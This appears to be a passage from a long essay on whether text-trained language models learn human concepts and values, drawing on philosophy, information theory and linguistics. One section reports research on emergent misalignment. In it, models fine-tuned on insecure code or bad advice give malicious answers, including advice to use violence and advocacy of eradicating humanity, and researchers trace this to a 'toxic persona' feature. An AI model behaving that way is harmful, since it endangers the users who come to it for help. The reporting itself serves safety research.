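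Jackson and his co-authors allow that this common element may be complicated. Wittgenstein held that games have no feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Suppose that chess and draughts share feature F₁, draughts and tennis share F₂, and tennis and football share F₃. Then all four games share the property of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃, which Jackson and his co-authors call a disjunctive commonality. They also argue that if right acts had nothing in common that could be described in neutral terms, people would be responding to a collection of acts with no pattern, and it would be incredible that they use the word "right" so consistently.

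Tsu collects several objections. Jay Garfield argues that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for "game". This is not very persuasive, because children learn the grammar of their language long before they can state its rules, and image classifiers learn patterns that nobody can write down. A stronger objection, from Eleanor Rosch's psychology, is that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn the features of typical members rather than a feature that every member has. However, typical features are themselves a pattern, and a model could learn them too.

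The objection closest to McDowell's own view is that the acts a concept covers are united by how members of the community respond to them, rather than by a pattern in the acts themselves. Tsu describes an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer would see as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, but still have no idea why they count as piety.

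This objection is less of a problem for a model trained on text. McDowell's outsider has to work from neutral features of the acts, but human writing also records people's responses to them, including reproaches, apologies, excuses and arguments about whether a remark was cruel or merely honest. So even if cruel acts have no neutral feature in common, a model could still learn the pattern in how people react to them.

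### Pain, horses and cruelty

Väyrynen accepts for the sake of argument that no description that avoids the concept of cruelty can specify everything "cruel" covers, but denies that this has anything to do with values. The same may be true of "painful", which is not an evaluative word. Some anatomical concepts are similar. Anatomical categories need not match molecular ones, because an animal can develop a structure normally even after researchers disable a gene involved, when other genes compensate. Philosophers have not even managed to define "horse" or "red" without using the concepts themselves.

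McDowell might have welcomed this, because he used Wittgenstein's ideas about rule-following to extend his point to mathematics. Väyrynen replies that the examples then show at most that cruelty does not reduce to something else. If Väyrynen is right, "cruel" and "horse" pose the same kind of problem for a model, and evidence that a model can learn one from text gives some reason to think it can learn the other. "Cruel" may still be harder to learn, because people disagree much more about which acts are cruel than about which animals are horses.

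### Predicting, grouping and caring

"Learning a community's values" can mean three things. A model might predict which acts the community will call cruel. It might group those acts by what is bad about them, so that what it learns about one affects how it treats the others. Or it might care about cruelty, meaning that it treats an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it. The first two do not guarantee the third, since a skilled torturer needs to understand cruelty very well to choose what will hurt most.

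McDowell connects prediction with grouping by arguing that nobody can predict how the word applies without understanding the evaluation. Some versions of the argument also require the learner to share the community's outlook. This is less plausible, since an atheist can often tell what believers will call blasphemous. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think a neutral pattern is enough for prediction. Väyrynen replies that even if prediction requires having the concept, this would not show that values play any special part. None of these arguments implies that a good predictor cares about those values.

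A model's correct use of "cruel" is therefore ambiguous evidence. If McDowell is right, it would show that the model understands the evaluation, but if Jackson and his co-authors are right, it might reflect only a neutral pattern. A better test of grouping would change how a model handles one kind of wrong and then check whether its handling of other kinds changes too.

### Training on insecure code

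Jan Betley and colleagues came across such a test by accident while fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python programming help, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's group named the effect emergent misalignment.

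A flaw in a program and advice to commit a violent crime have little in common when described without value judgments, but a decent person would not knowingly give either to someone who asked for help. One explanation of the effect is that the model represents both as the same kind of thing, so training it to give one made it more likely to give the other.

Betley's controls support this. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. As with the spinal tap, the educational purpose changes what kind of act it is. A model that responded only to the flaws in the code should have reacted the same way to both insecure versions. But the control is imperfect, because the requests were also worded differently and the model could have responded to the wording.

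Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples of bad behaviour, so they suggest the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

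Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four smaller models. They trained each on subtly harmful answers in one field, then asked it eight unrelated open-ended questions 30 times each. A second model scored the answers. This table gives the percentage that were both coherent and clearly misaligned:

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
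|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

After training on good answers in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. But even the worst-affected model's behaviour had not changed completely, since about two-thirds of its answers were not clearly misaligned.

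### A villain inside the network

Both groups looked for the cause using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activity before and after the harmful training and found ten features that strongly controlled the misconduct. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The written reasoning of some OpenAI reasoning models also described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

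Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

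This suggests that the models learned a grouping from human stories, in which the same characters lie, steal and seize power. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did. The grouping could still have come from human stories, because a model can learn what tyrants do from a story without learning to give tyrannical advice itself, which it learns from examples of an assistant giving such advice. The link to human writing is indirect, because the web documents stood in for training data that the developers have not published.

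Villainy is also a cruder category than wrongdoing. The host who forgets to invite someone might be cruel without being a villain, and people criticise characters they otherwise like for being tactless or cowardly. The features are good evidence that models group together the kinds of wrong that villains commit, but they provide little evidence about whether models draw the finer distinctions that interested McDowell.

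### One grouping or several

Giordani proposes a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how close hundreds of test questions were to the fine-tuning requests in the original model's representations. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and training data. When they instructed the original models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between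 distance and malice. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

A test question's distance from the training data explains where misconduct appears better than why it occurs at all. Wang and colleagues used the same requests for their good and bad advice, so a test question was equally far from both sets, but only the bad advice made models malicious.

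Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with a single grouping. They looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that separated misaligned answers from good ones. In Olmo, the directions produced by training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated (−0.04). In the version trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Olmo therefore does not seem to represent bad medical advice and insecure code as the same kind of wrong. GPT-4o may do so, since Wang and colleagues found one feature active in all its misaligned versions. The grouping may therefore differ between models.

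Domingues and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning can change some kinds of misconduct more than others. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but it increased discrimination by 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions typically differed by 0.28 on the kind of misconduct where they differed most, about four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. One model, Gemma 4 31B, became much more deceptive (0.43) but hardly more discriminatory (0.01). These differences count against the idea that a single internal mechanism controls all of a model's wrongdoing, but they do not show that its categories are unlike ours, because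 people also distinguish liars from bigots.

These experiments provide no evidence that the models care about right and wrong, and some evidence that a model can understand the difference without caring about it. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misconduct of a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such fast recoveries can be misleading, because the apparent speed in its experiments was largely due to a difference in length between the harmful and harmless training answers. After correcting for this, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. It is probable that the models retain much of their knowledge of which acts are wrong and that the training changes how they use it, since they seem unlikely to forget and relearn it each time.

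## Mathematical results on what can be recovered from text

Several recent mathematical results concern what a learner could recover from text. Unlike an experiment, which shows what particular models have learned, a theorem can cover every learner that predicts well enough, including ones nobody has built, but only where its assumptions hold. Most disagreement about these results is over how realistic their assumptions are.

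### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One reason to expect a model to share our concepts is that the world itself favours them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides this idea into three claims:

1. **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much simpler than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
2. **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
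3. **Convergence.** Many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical. The third is more mathematical, because it might be possible to prove which systems will learn which summaries.

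Readers who replied to *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even people do not converge on the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. Wentworth answered that a mind's values influence which of the world's distinct concepts it uses, but not which ones are available. An alien that observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree because, as he wrote, "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data."

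This answer keeps the hypothesis tenable by narrowing it. If the answer is right, two minds in the same world could use different concepts because they care about different things, so the hypothesis does not predict that a model will prioritize things as people do.

The hypothesis is also about minds that learn from the physical world, whereas a text-trained model learns from what people write about it. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that this matters even for the concept "tree". People have some procedure for judging whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. A model that predicts people's behaviour has to learn this procedure, since people will treat the fake as a tree. It gains much less from learning which things really are trees.

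That is a serious problem for using a model to find out what is really a tree. It is less of a problem for the claim that models learn human concepts, because a model that made the same mistakes as people would have learned their category faithfully. The post also acknowledges that people are trying to refer to real trees and would accept correction from a biology textbook. The training data includes textbooks and stories about people discovering that a tree was plastic, so training gives a model some incentive to learn both how people judge trees at a glance and what would change their minds.

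### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of the convergence claim in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a hidden variable, or latent, to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, and their latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, meaning that the value of hers can be worked out from the value of his.

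The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies **mediation** if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ satisfies **redundancy** if it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, including the position and speed of every molecule. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature of both, so temperature is redundant. Once someone knows the temperature, studying the molecules in one chunk adds practically nothing to what they know about those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

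Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines Alice's. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature of a gas, and Bob's doesn't determine whether the gas is at 10 or 30 degrees. Then even if Bob knew the value of his latent, he could learn more about the second chunk of gas by measuring the first. This contradicts mediation, so Bob's latent must determine the temperature, whatever else it includes. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different descriptions.

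They also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is fully known. Alice's guarantee must hold for this choice, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Real concepts will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The same side nearly always wins both batches. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's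 bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that winner.

The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob already assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The theorem therefore describes agents who have finished learning about X₁ and X₂, and does not show that a network will reach that point. People and language models also predict different things. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that people are bad at next-token prediction, which requires knowing how often writers choose each of several equivalent phrasings. A model may also have to treat "tree" as a different token depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space. Alice and Bob only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, and a person and a model might still agree about the content of two documents, if not their exact wording. But Alice and Bob must also divide the world into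 X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each must have a latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee still allows Bob to use X₁ as his latent, which corresponds to a model that has memorised the first document word for word. The memorised text determines Alice's concept, so someone could work the concept out from it, but the model need not have grouped anything together. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to avoid this, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. This intuition is plausible, but they do not prove it.

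### Is "weed" a natural concept?

Temperature is an easy case because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post thought "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts. The commenter also suggested that an unnatural concept could become natural if influential agents used it, since it would then help predict distant events, and Wentworth agreed.

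"Weed" is a good test of this suggestion because the category depends on human interests. A weed is roughly a plant growing where people don't want it. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss this example, so what follows is an inference from their conditions.

Suppose first that X₁ and X₂ are the complete physical details of two dandelions on the same lawn. Redundancy fails because you can't tell from either plant's physical details whether it is a weed. A dandelion that someone is growing for salad has the same leaves and roots as a weed. Mediation also fails, because the fact that both plants are weeds doesn't explain why both have toothed leaves.

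Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two long accounts of the lawn, one by its owner and one by a gardener. Both writers describe digging out the dandelions and complain that they have come back. Either account makes it almost certain that the dandelions are weeds, so the concept comes close to satisfying redundancy. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because the accounts also share information about the size of the lawn and the weather that spring, so "weed" by itself is not a natural latent for the documents.

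However, in the proof, only Bob's latent has to mediate. If either account alone shows that the dandelions are weeds, any latent that fully explains why the accounts agree must determine whether they are weeds. A model that captured everything the two accounts have in common would therefore have this information, but a botanist who studied only the plants would not. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that text can convey categories that depend on human interests.

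The support is limited to what people reliably write down. If most accounts of a garden mentioned the dandelions without revealing whether anyone minded them, redundancy would fail for documents too. The argument also concerns only the boundary of the category, so it doesn't imply that a model would classify the dandelion as a more typical weed than a stray potato plant, or represent how much people care about either.

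### How much one utterance reveals

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by asking a different question. It considers a speaker who has a meaning M in mind and produces an utterance U in a context C. The context includes everything other than the utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they said earlier. A reader tries to work out M from U alone.

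Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance, and H(M|U,C) is what remains for someone who also knows the context. The difference between them is the information that context adds, which is written I(M;C|U):

I(M;C|U) = H(M|U) − H(M|U,C)

Rearranging this gives the equation at the centre of their argument:

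H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

People usually understand one another, so H(M|U,C) is probably small. If so, context could resolve nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave.

To turn this into a limit on accuracy, suppose that a reader guesses the meaning and is right with probability p. Someone who wanted to find out the true meaning could first ask whether the guess was right. The answer is worth at most H₂(p) bits, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If the guess was wrong, the true meaning is one of the others, and identifying it takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits, where |M| is the number of possible meanings. The total must cover the uncertainty that the utterance left:

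H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(|M| − 1)

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It applies to a language model because the model computes its representation from the utterance, so the representation cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does, even if the model is trained on more text.

Suppose someone finds a note that says only "Ask her", and the writer might have meant any of nine women. If 2 bits of uncertainty remain after reading the note, Fano's inequality gives 2 ≤ H₂(p) + 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reader identifies the right woman and the 3 is log₂ 8. At p = 0.65 the right-hand side is 0.93 + 1.05 = 1.98, slightly less than 2, so p can be at most about 0.646, whether the reader is a human or a machine.

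The reader may do far worse than this limit. The reader can reach it only if one woman has a 65% chance of being the right one and the other eight are equally likely. If the reader can rule out five women and has no reason to prefer any of the remaining four, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but the best possible accuracy is 25%.

### Missing pronouns and imprecise colours

Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so a question that literally reads "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The dataset contained 904,996 short utterances, 20.3% of which had a dropped pronoun, with 12 possible pronouns. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify the intended pronoun from the internal representations of six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Three of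 the models were trained on text alone, and three could also process images.

A simple baseline, which copied the pronoun if the sentence had one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. The models did not do much better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93%. But the calculation divides utterances into only 13 forms, one for each pronoun and one for sentences without any. It appears to leave out clues elsewhere in the sentence, so a model that used them well could in principle exceed the ceiling without violating Fano's inequality. The models' failure to do much better than the baseline is more informative, since it suggests that the other words in these short sentences gave them little help.

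The colour experiment used a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. They trained small networks to predict the chip's colour from a model's representation of the description alone. Each colour was a point in a three-dimensional space, with each dimension running from 0 to 1, and they measured how often the prediction fell within a fixed distance of the right colour. For a distance of 0.2, they calculated a ceiling of 70%, and every model scored below it.

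The proof behind this second ceiling has a gap. It divides the space of colours into regions and assumes that anyone who guesses a colour to within the permitted distance has also identified its region, which is not true near a border. If the colour is always one of two almost identical shades on opposite sides of a border, a person who guesses the shade halfway between them will always be close enough but will not know which region is correct. The 70% figure is therefore not a strict limit. The models still recovered the colours imprecisely, as one would expect given that "purple" covers many shades.

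Both experiments concern what a speaker meant on one occasion, not whether a learner can acquire a shared concept. The reader of the note may understand "her" and still not know whom to ask. Nobody can tell from "I saw a bird" which bird the speaker saw, but thousands of sentences about birds can teach a reader a great deal about what counts as one. Cheng and Cotterell's argument that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn" is right about the intention behind a particular utterance, but it doesn't imply that a concept can't be learned because single utterances leave something open. Their definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, and a model that reads the whole conversation has access to that part.

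Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are languages in which no learner could work out from text which expressions mean the same thing, even with unlimited data and some help with meaning. But this doesn't show that English is one of those languages. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences cannot, in general, be certain of identifying the grammar. Language models still learned to write grammatical English, by estimating how probable sentences are rather than identifying the grammar exactly.

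### Recovering the concepts behind a text

Other researchers have tried to describe what a perfect next-token predictor would contain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts such as topic and sentiment produce all text. In their model, the concepts c generate both the passage so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) · p(y|c) · p(c)

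The sum runs over every combination of concepts. The equation implies that the passage and the next token are independent once the concepts are known, which is the mediation condition.

Their main theorem is an identifiability result, meaning a proof that the observed data determine the hidden variables up to some specified ambiguity. A language model turns the passage into a list of numbers, f(x), and compares it with another list, g(y), for each possible next token. Under certain conditions, a model that predicts perfectly will satisfy

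f(x) ≈ A · log p(c|x) + b

Here log p(c|x) lists the logarithm of the probability of each combination of concepts, given the passage. A is a fixed table of weights, and b is a fixed list of numbers. The model's representation is therefore a linear mixture of these log probabilities.

The proof relies on a form of Bayes' rule that holds for every combination of concepts:

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y)

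The first term on the right does not depend on the passage. The second contains the probabilities that the theorem recovers, and the third is a source of error. On the model's side, the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens depends only on f(x) and the difference between the tokens' lists. Comparing enough tokens therefore gives simultaneous equations that one can solve for f(x).

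The error becomes negligible only if the text almost completely determines which concepts produced it. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to individual concepts and likewise requires H(c|x), the uncertainty about a concept given the text, to be close to zero. Cheng and Cotterell emphasize how much the words leave open, but whether that conflicts with this requirement depends on the concept. A passage usually makes its topic and tense obvious, though it may not reveal whom the writer meant by "her" or whether a compliment was sincere. The theorem is therefore most plausible for concepts that are easy to identify from the text.

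The theorem also requires the tokens used in the equations to imply nearly the same things about the concepts; otherwise, the error may not disappear. This condition is harder to accept because the weights in A come from differences in what those tokens imply, so small differences also weaken the signal the theorem is supposed to recover.

The result also does not identify individual concepts. Suppose a model represents whether a passage is about gardening and whether it is hostile. It might store the two quantities separately, or store their sum and their difference. A researcher who doesn't know the weights used to combine them can't tell how to separate them, because many different ways of doing so fit equally well. The 2026 paper addresses this by assuming that only a few concepts apply to any one passage and favouring solutions that fit this assumption. Choosing one description requires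 something beyond the data, as in Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue".

Liu and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are human-interpretable concepts, and *Concept Component Analysis* makes this part of its definition of a concept. The proofs don't depend on this assumption. If variables that no person would recognise had generated the text and met the same conditions, a perfect predictor would represent a mixture of those variables instead. The theorems therefore show only that, if human concepts generated the text in the required way, learning to predict it would recover them.

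The assumption that people's concepts shape the text they write is partly reasonable, because a person who writes about a bird usually has the concept of a bird, and it affects their choice of words. But training text also reflects website templates, spelling mistakes and computer logs, and a perfect predictor would have to represent whatever produced those as well. Different sets of hidden variables can also generate exactly the same text. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and use redundancy to single out variables that anyone who explains the data must be able to recover. The identifiability theorems do not provide a comparable way to show that the concepts in people's heads are the ones that matter.

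Their hidden variables also leave out most of what psychologists study about categories. Each concept takes one of a fixed list of values, so a passage either concerns a bird or does not. The model's representation can reflect the probability that a passage is about a bird, but this is different from how typical the bird is. A passage about a penguin is clearly about a bird, yet people consider penguins unusual birds. Likewise, p(c) measures how often a concept underlies a piece of writing, not how much it matters to the writer.

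## What written text records and omits of human concerns

How often people write about something depends partly on how much it matters to them. They coin words for what they need to discuss, and they write down what they think is worth telling. Both choices affect what a model trained on the text can learn about human priorities.

### Words for what people need to discuss

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist Stephen Wolfram estimates that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. He points out that these seem to be enough to describe the world partly because people invented them for the things they care about. We could name every detailed pattern of clouds, but we rarely need to discuss clouds that closely. Neural networks can form millions of groupings, and he expects most of them to match no existing word.

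Linguists call this pressure on vocabulary communicative need, and several studies have measured it. *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (Khishigsuren et al., 2025) used 1,574 bilingual dictionaries to check claims that a language has unusually many words for some topic, as Mongolian reportedly has for horses. The study confirmed 147 of the 163 claims it tested. According to a Scientific American report, the study's scores depend on the share of dictionary entries that mention a concept. The report also says that Arabic, Farsi and Indigenous Australian languages have many words for the desert. A dictionary may also reflect its compiler's interests, but that is unlikely to explain so many confirmed claims.

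*Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages* finds a similar pattern for more than a thousand concepts. The more often people mention a concept, on average across dozens of languages, the more of the world's languages tend to have a word for it. This is only a correlation, and having a word for a thing could also make people mention it more. The communication games in *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification* (2021) give better evidence of cause. Players had to guess which of two meanings a partner's word stood for. Every meaning came up equally often, but the players' needs still affected which meanings shared a word.

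A model trained on text starts with distinctions that people found useful. But people don't always need more distinctions among the things they value more. English has far more words for kinds of hat than for kinds of kidney, although people value their kidneys more than their hats.

### Small numbers and round numbers

Researchers can measure this kind of selection precisely for numbers. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted how often books in six languages mention each number from 1 to 99. Frequency falls roughly as 1/n², so a number twice as large gets about a quarter as many mentions. If the rule held exactly, 1 and 2 would receive more than 75% of all mentions in this range, and the numbers from 1 to 6 more than 90%, according to *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process* (2025).

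One explanation is that people encounter three of something more often than 27. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* uses this greater need for small numbers to explain why some languages distinguish finely only among small numbers. Pajot and colleagues object that this account assumes the 1/n² pattern instead of explaining it. They propose that people use a number more when it is easy to build from smaller ones by adding and multiplying. In all six languages, 24 (2 × 2 × 2 × 3) is more common than 26 (2 × 13), although the number words are equally simple. However, their model does not predict the large peaks at multiples of ten.

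Conventions of speech help to explain those peaks. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers from British speech and writing, and found that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. A speaker may describe 99 people at a lecture as 100, and people say "ten minutes" rather than "600 seconds". The frequency of "100" therefore overstates how often people encounter exactly a hundred things, and the frequency of "ten" depends partly on the units people choose.

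These frequencies appear to affect models. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) found that the more often a number appears in text, the more spread out three models' internal representations of it were, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85. Frequency falls regularly as numbers get larger, so this correlation could partly reflect size. But *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with a number's frequency online (0.84) than with its size (0.70).

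### The remarkable and the obvious

People also leave out a great deal that they have words for. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text:

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
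| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |
| my, your, his or her eye(s) | 18,455,030 | my, your, his or her spleen | 47,216 |

Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

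Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why people mention some things and omit others. First, the philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they shouldn't tell people what they already know. Second, speakers want to be interesting. They will mention even unsurprising things that they value enough, so a report on a forest fire covers the people killed and the houses lost but not the chipmunks. A scratch on someone's left arm is unusual but too trivial to mention.

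Frequency in text is therefore evidence of salience, but it is a distorted measure of both fact and importance. In the table, murder appears much more often than breathing, although people breathe far more often than they murder and need to breathe to live. Eyes appear nearly 400 times as often as spleens, which exaggerates the difference in their importance. The distortion also varies with the kind of writing, since a sports page and a business newspaper overreport different events.

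A learner that does more than count how often things are mentioned can recover some of what text omits, because writers reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Even "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have some.

### Yellow bananas

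Colour is a simple test of whether models make this correction. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours, then put similar questions to text-trained models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For objects with one usual colour, the models matched what people write about colours more closely than what people believe about them. The models' rankings of the colours had an average correlation of 0.63 with rankings based on counts of phrases like "green banana", and 0.40 with people's rankings.

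Those models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. For the 198 objects with a single usual colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time, and RoBERTa scored 43%. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% and Google's PaLM scored 81%. With larger versions of PaLM, the correlation between the model's answers and people's across all 521 objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

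Without the examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 71% and PaLM 53%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that phrase counts miss longer passages, so the models may have memorised explicit statements of an object's colour. Even so, a model that followed only the most frequent phrases would not have done this well. Scale seems to have removed much of the reporting bias for this kind of fact.

Images also helped in the earlier study, in which Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers to read colours out of several models' representations. The average correlation with people's rankings was 0.64 for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and 0.55 for RoBERTa. But people who write captions leave out what the picture makes obvious. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of captions in a huge web collection describe how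 objects are positioned relative to one another, and another 0.1% mention something absent. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

Thirty-two versions of CLIP, differing in size and amount of training, answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. More training and larger models helped with counting, but hardly at all with position, absence, or whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. Changing the instructions to caption writers was much more effective. When paid participants described 100 photographs, two captions correctly mentioned something absent under ordinary instructions, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for this.

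The models had different tasks, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that scale corrects colour judgements. CLIP can often match a caption to a picture by recognising the objects, without learning what "left of" means. Recognising objects helps less when a model must predict every word. Colours are also easier to learn from pictures, because black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look quite different. Kamath and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2024 that generate text. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position and 97% on before and after, but only 65% on absence. Its training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its performance came from scale and how much from data collected for the purpose. The results therefore do not establish that scale fails for current models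 in general.

Correcting a model's factual errors does not determine which facts it will treat as important. A model that correctly identifies bananas as yellow also has to learn that a description of a fruit bowl seldom needs to mention their color. Tests of models' summaries measure this skill more directly than tests of factual accuracy do.

### Dogs' legs and red barns

Some sentences state obvious facts, such as "dogs have four legs" and "barns are red". These are generics, which make a claim about a kind of thing without specifying how many members of that kind the claim covers. People do not judge generics by counting the members that fit. They accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", though more lions are male than have manes.

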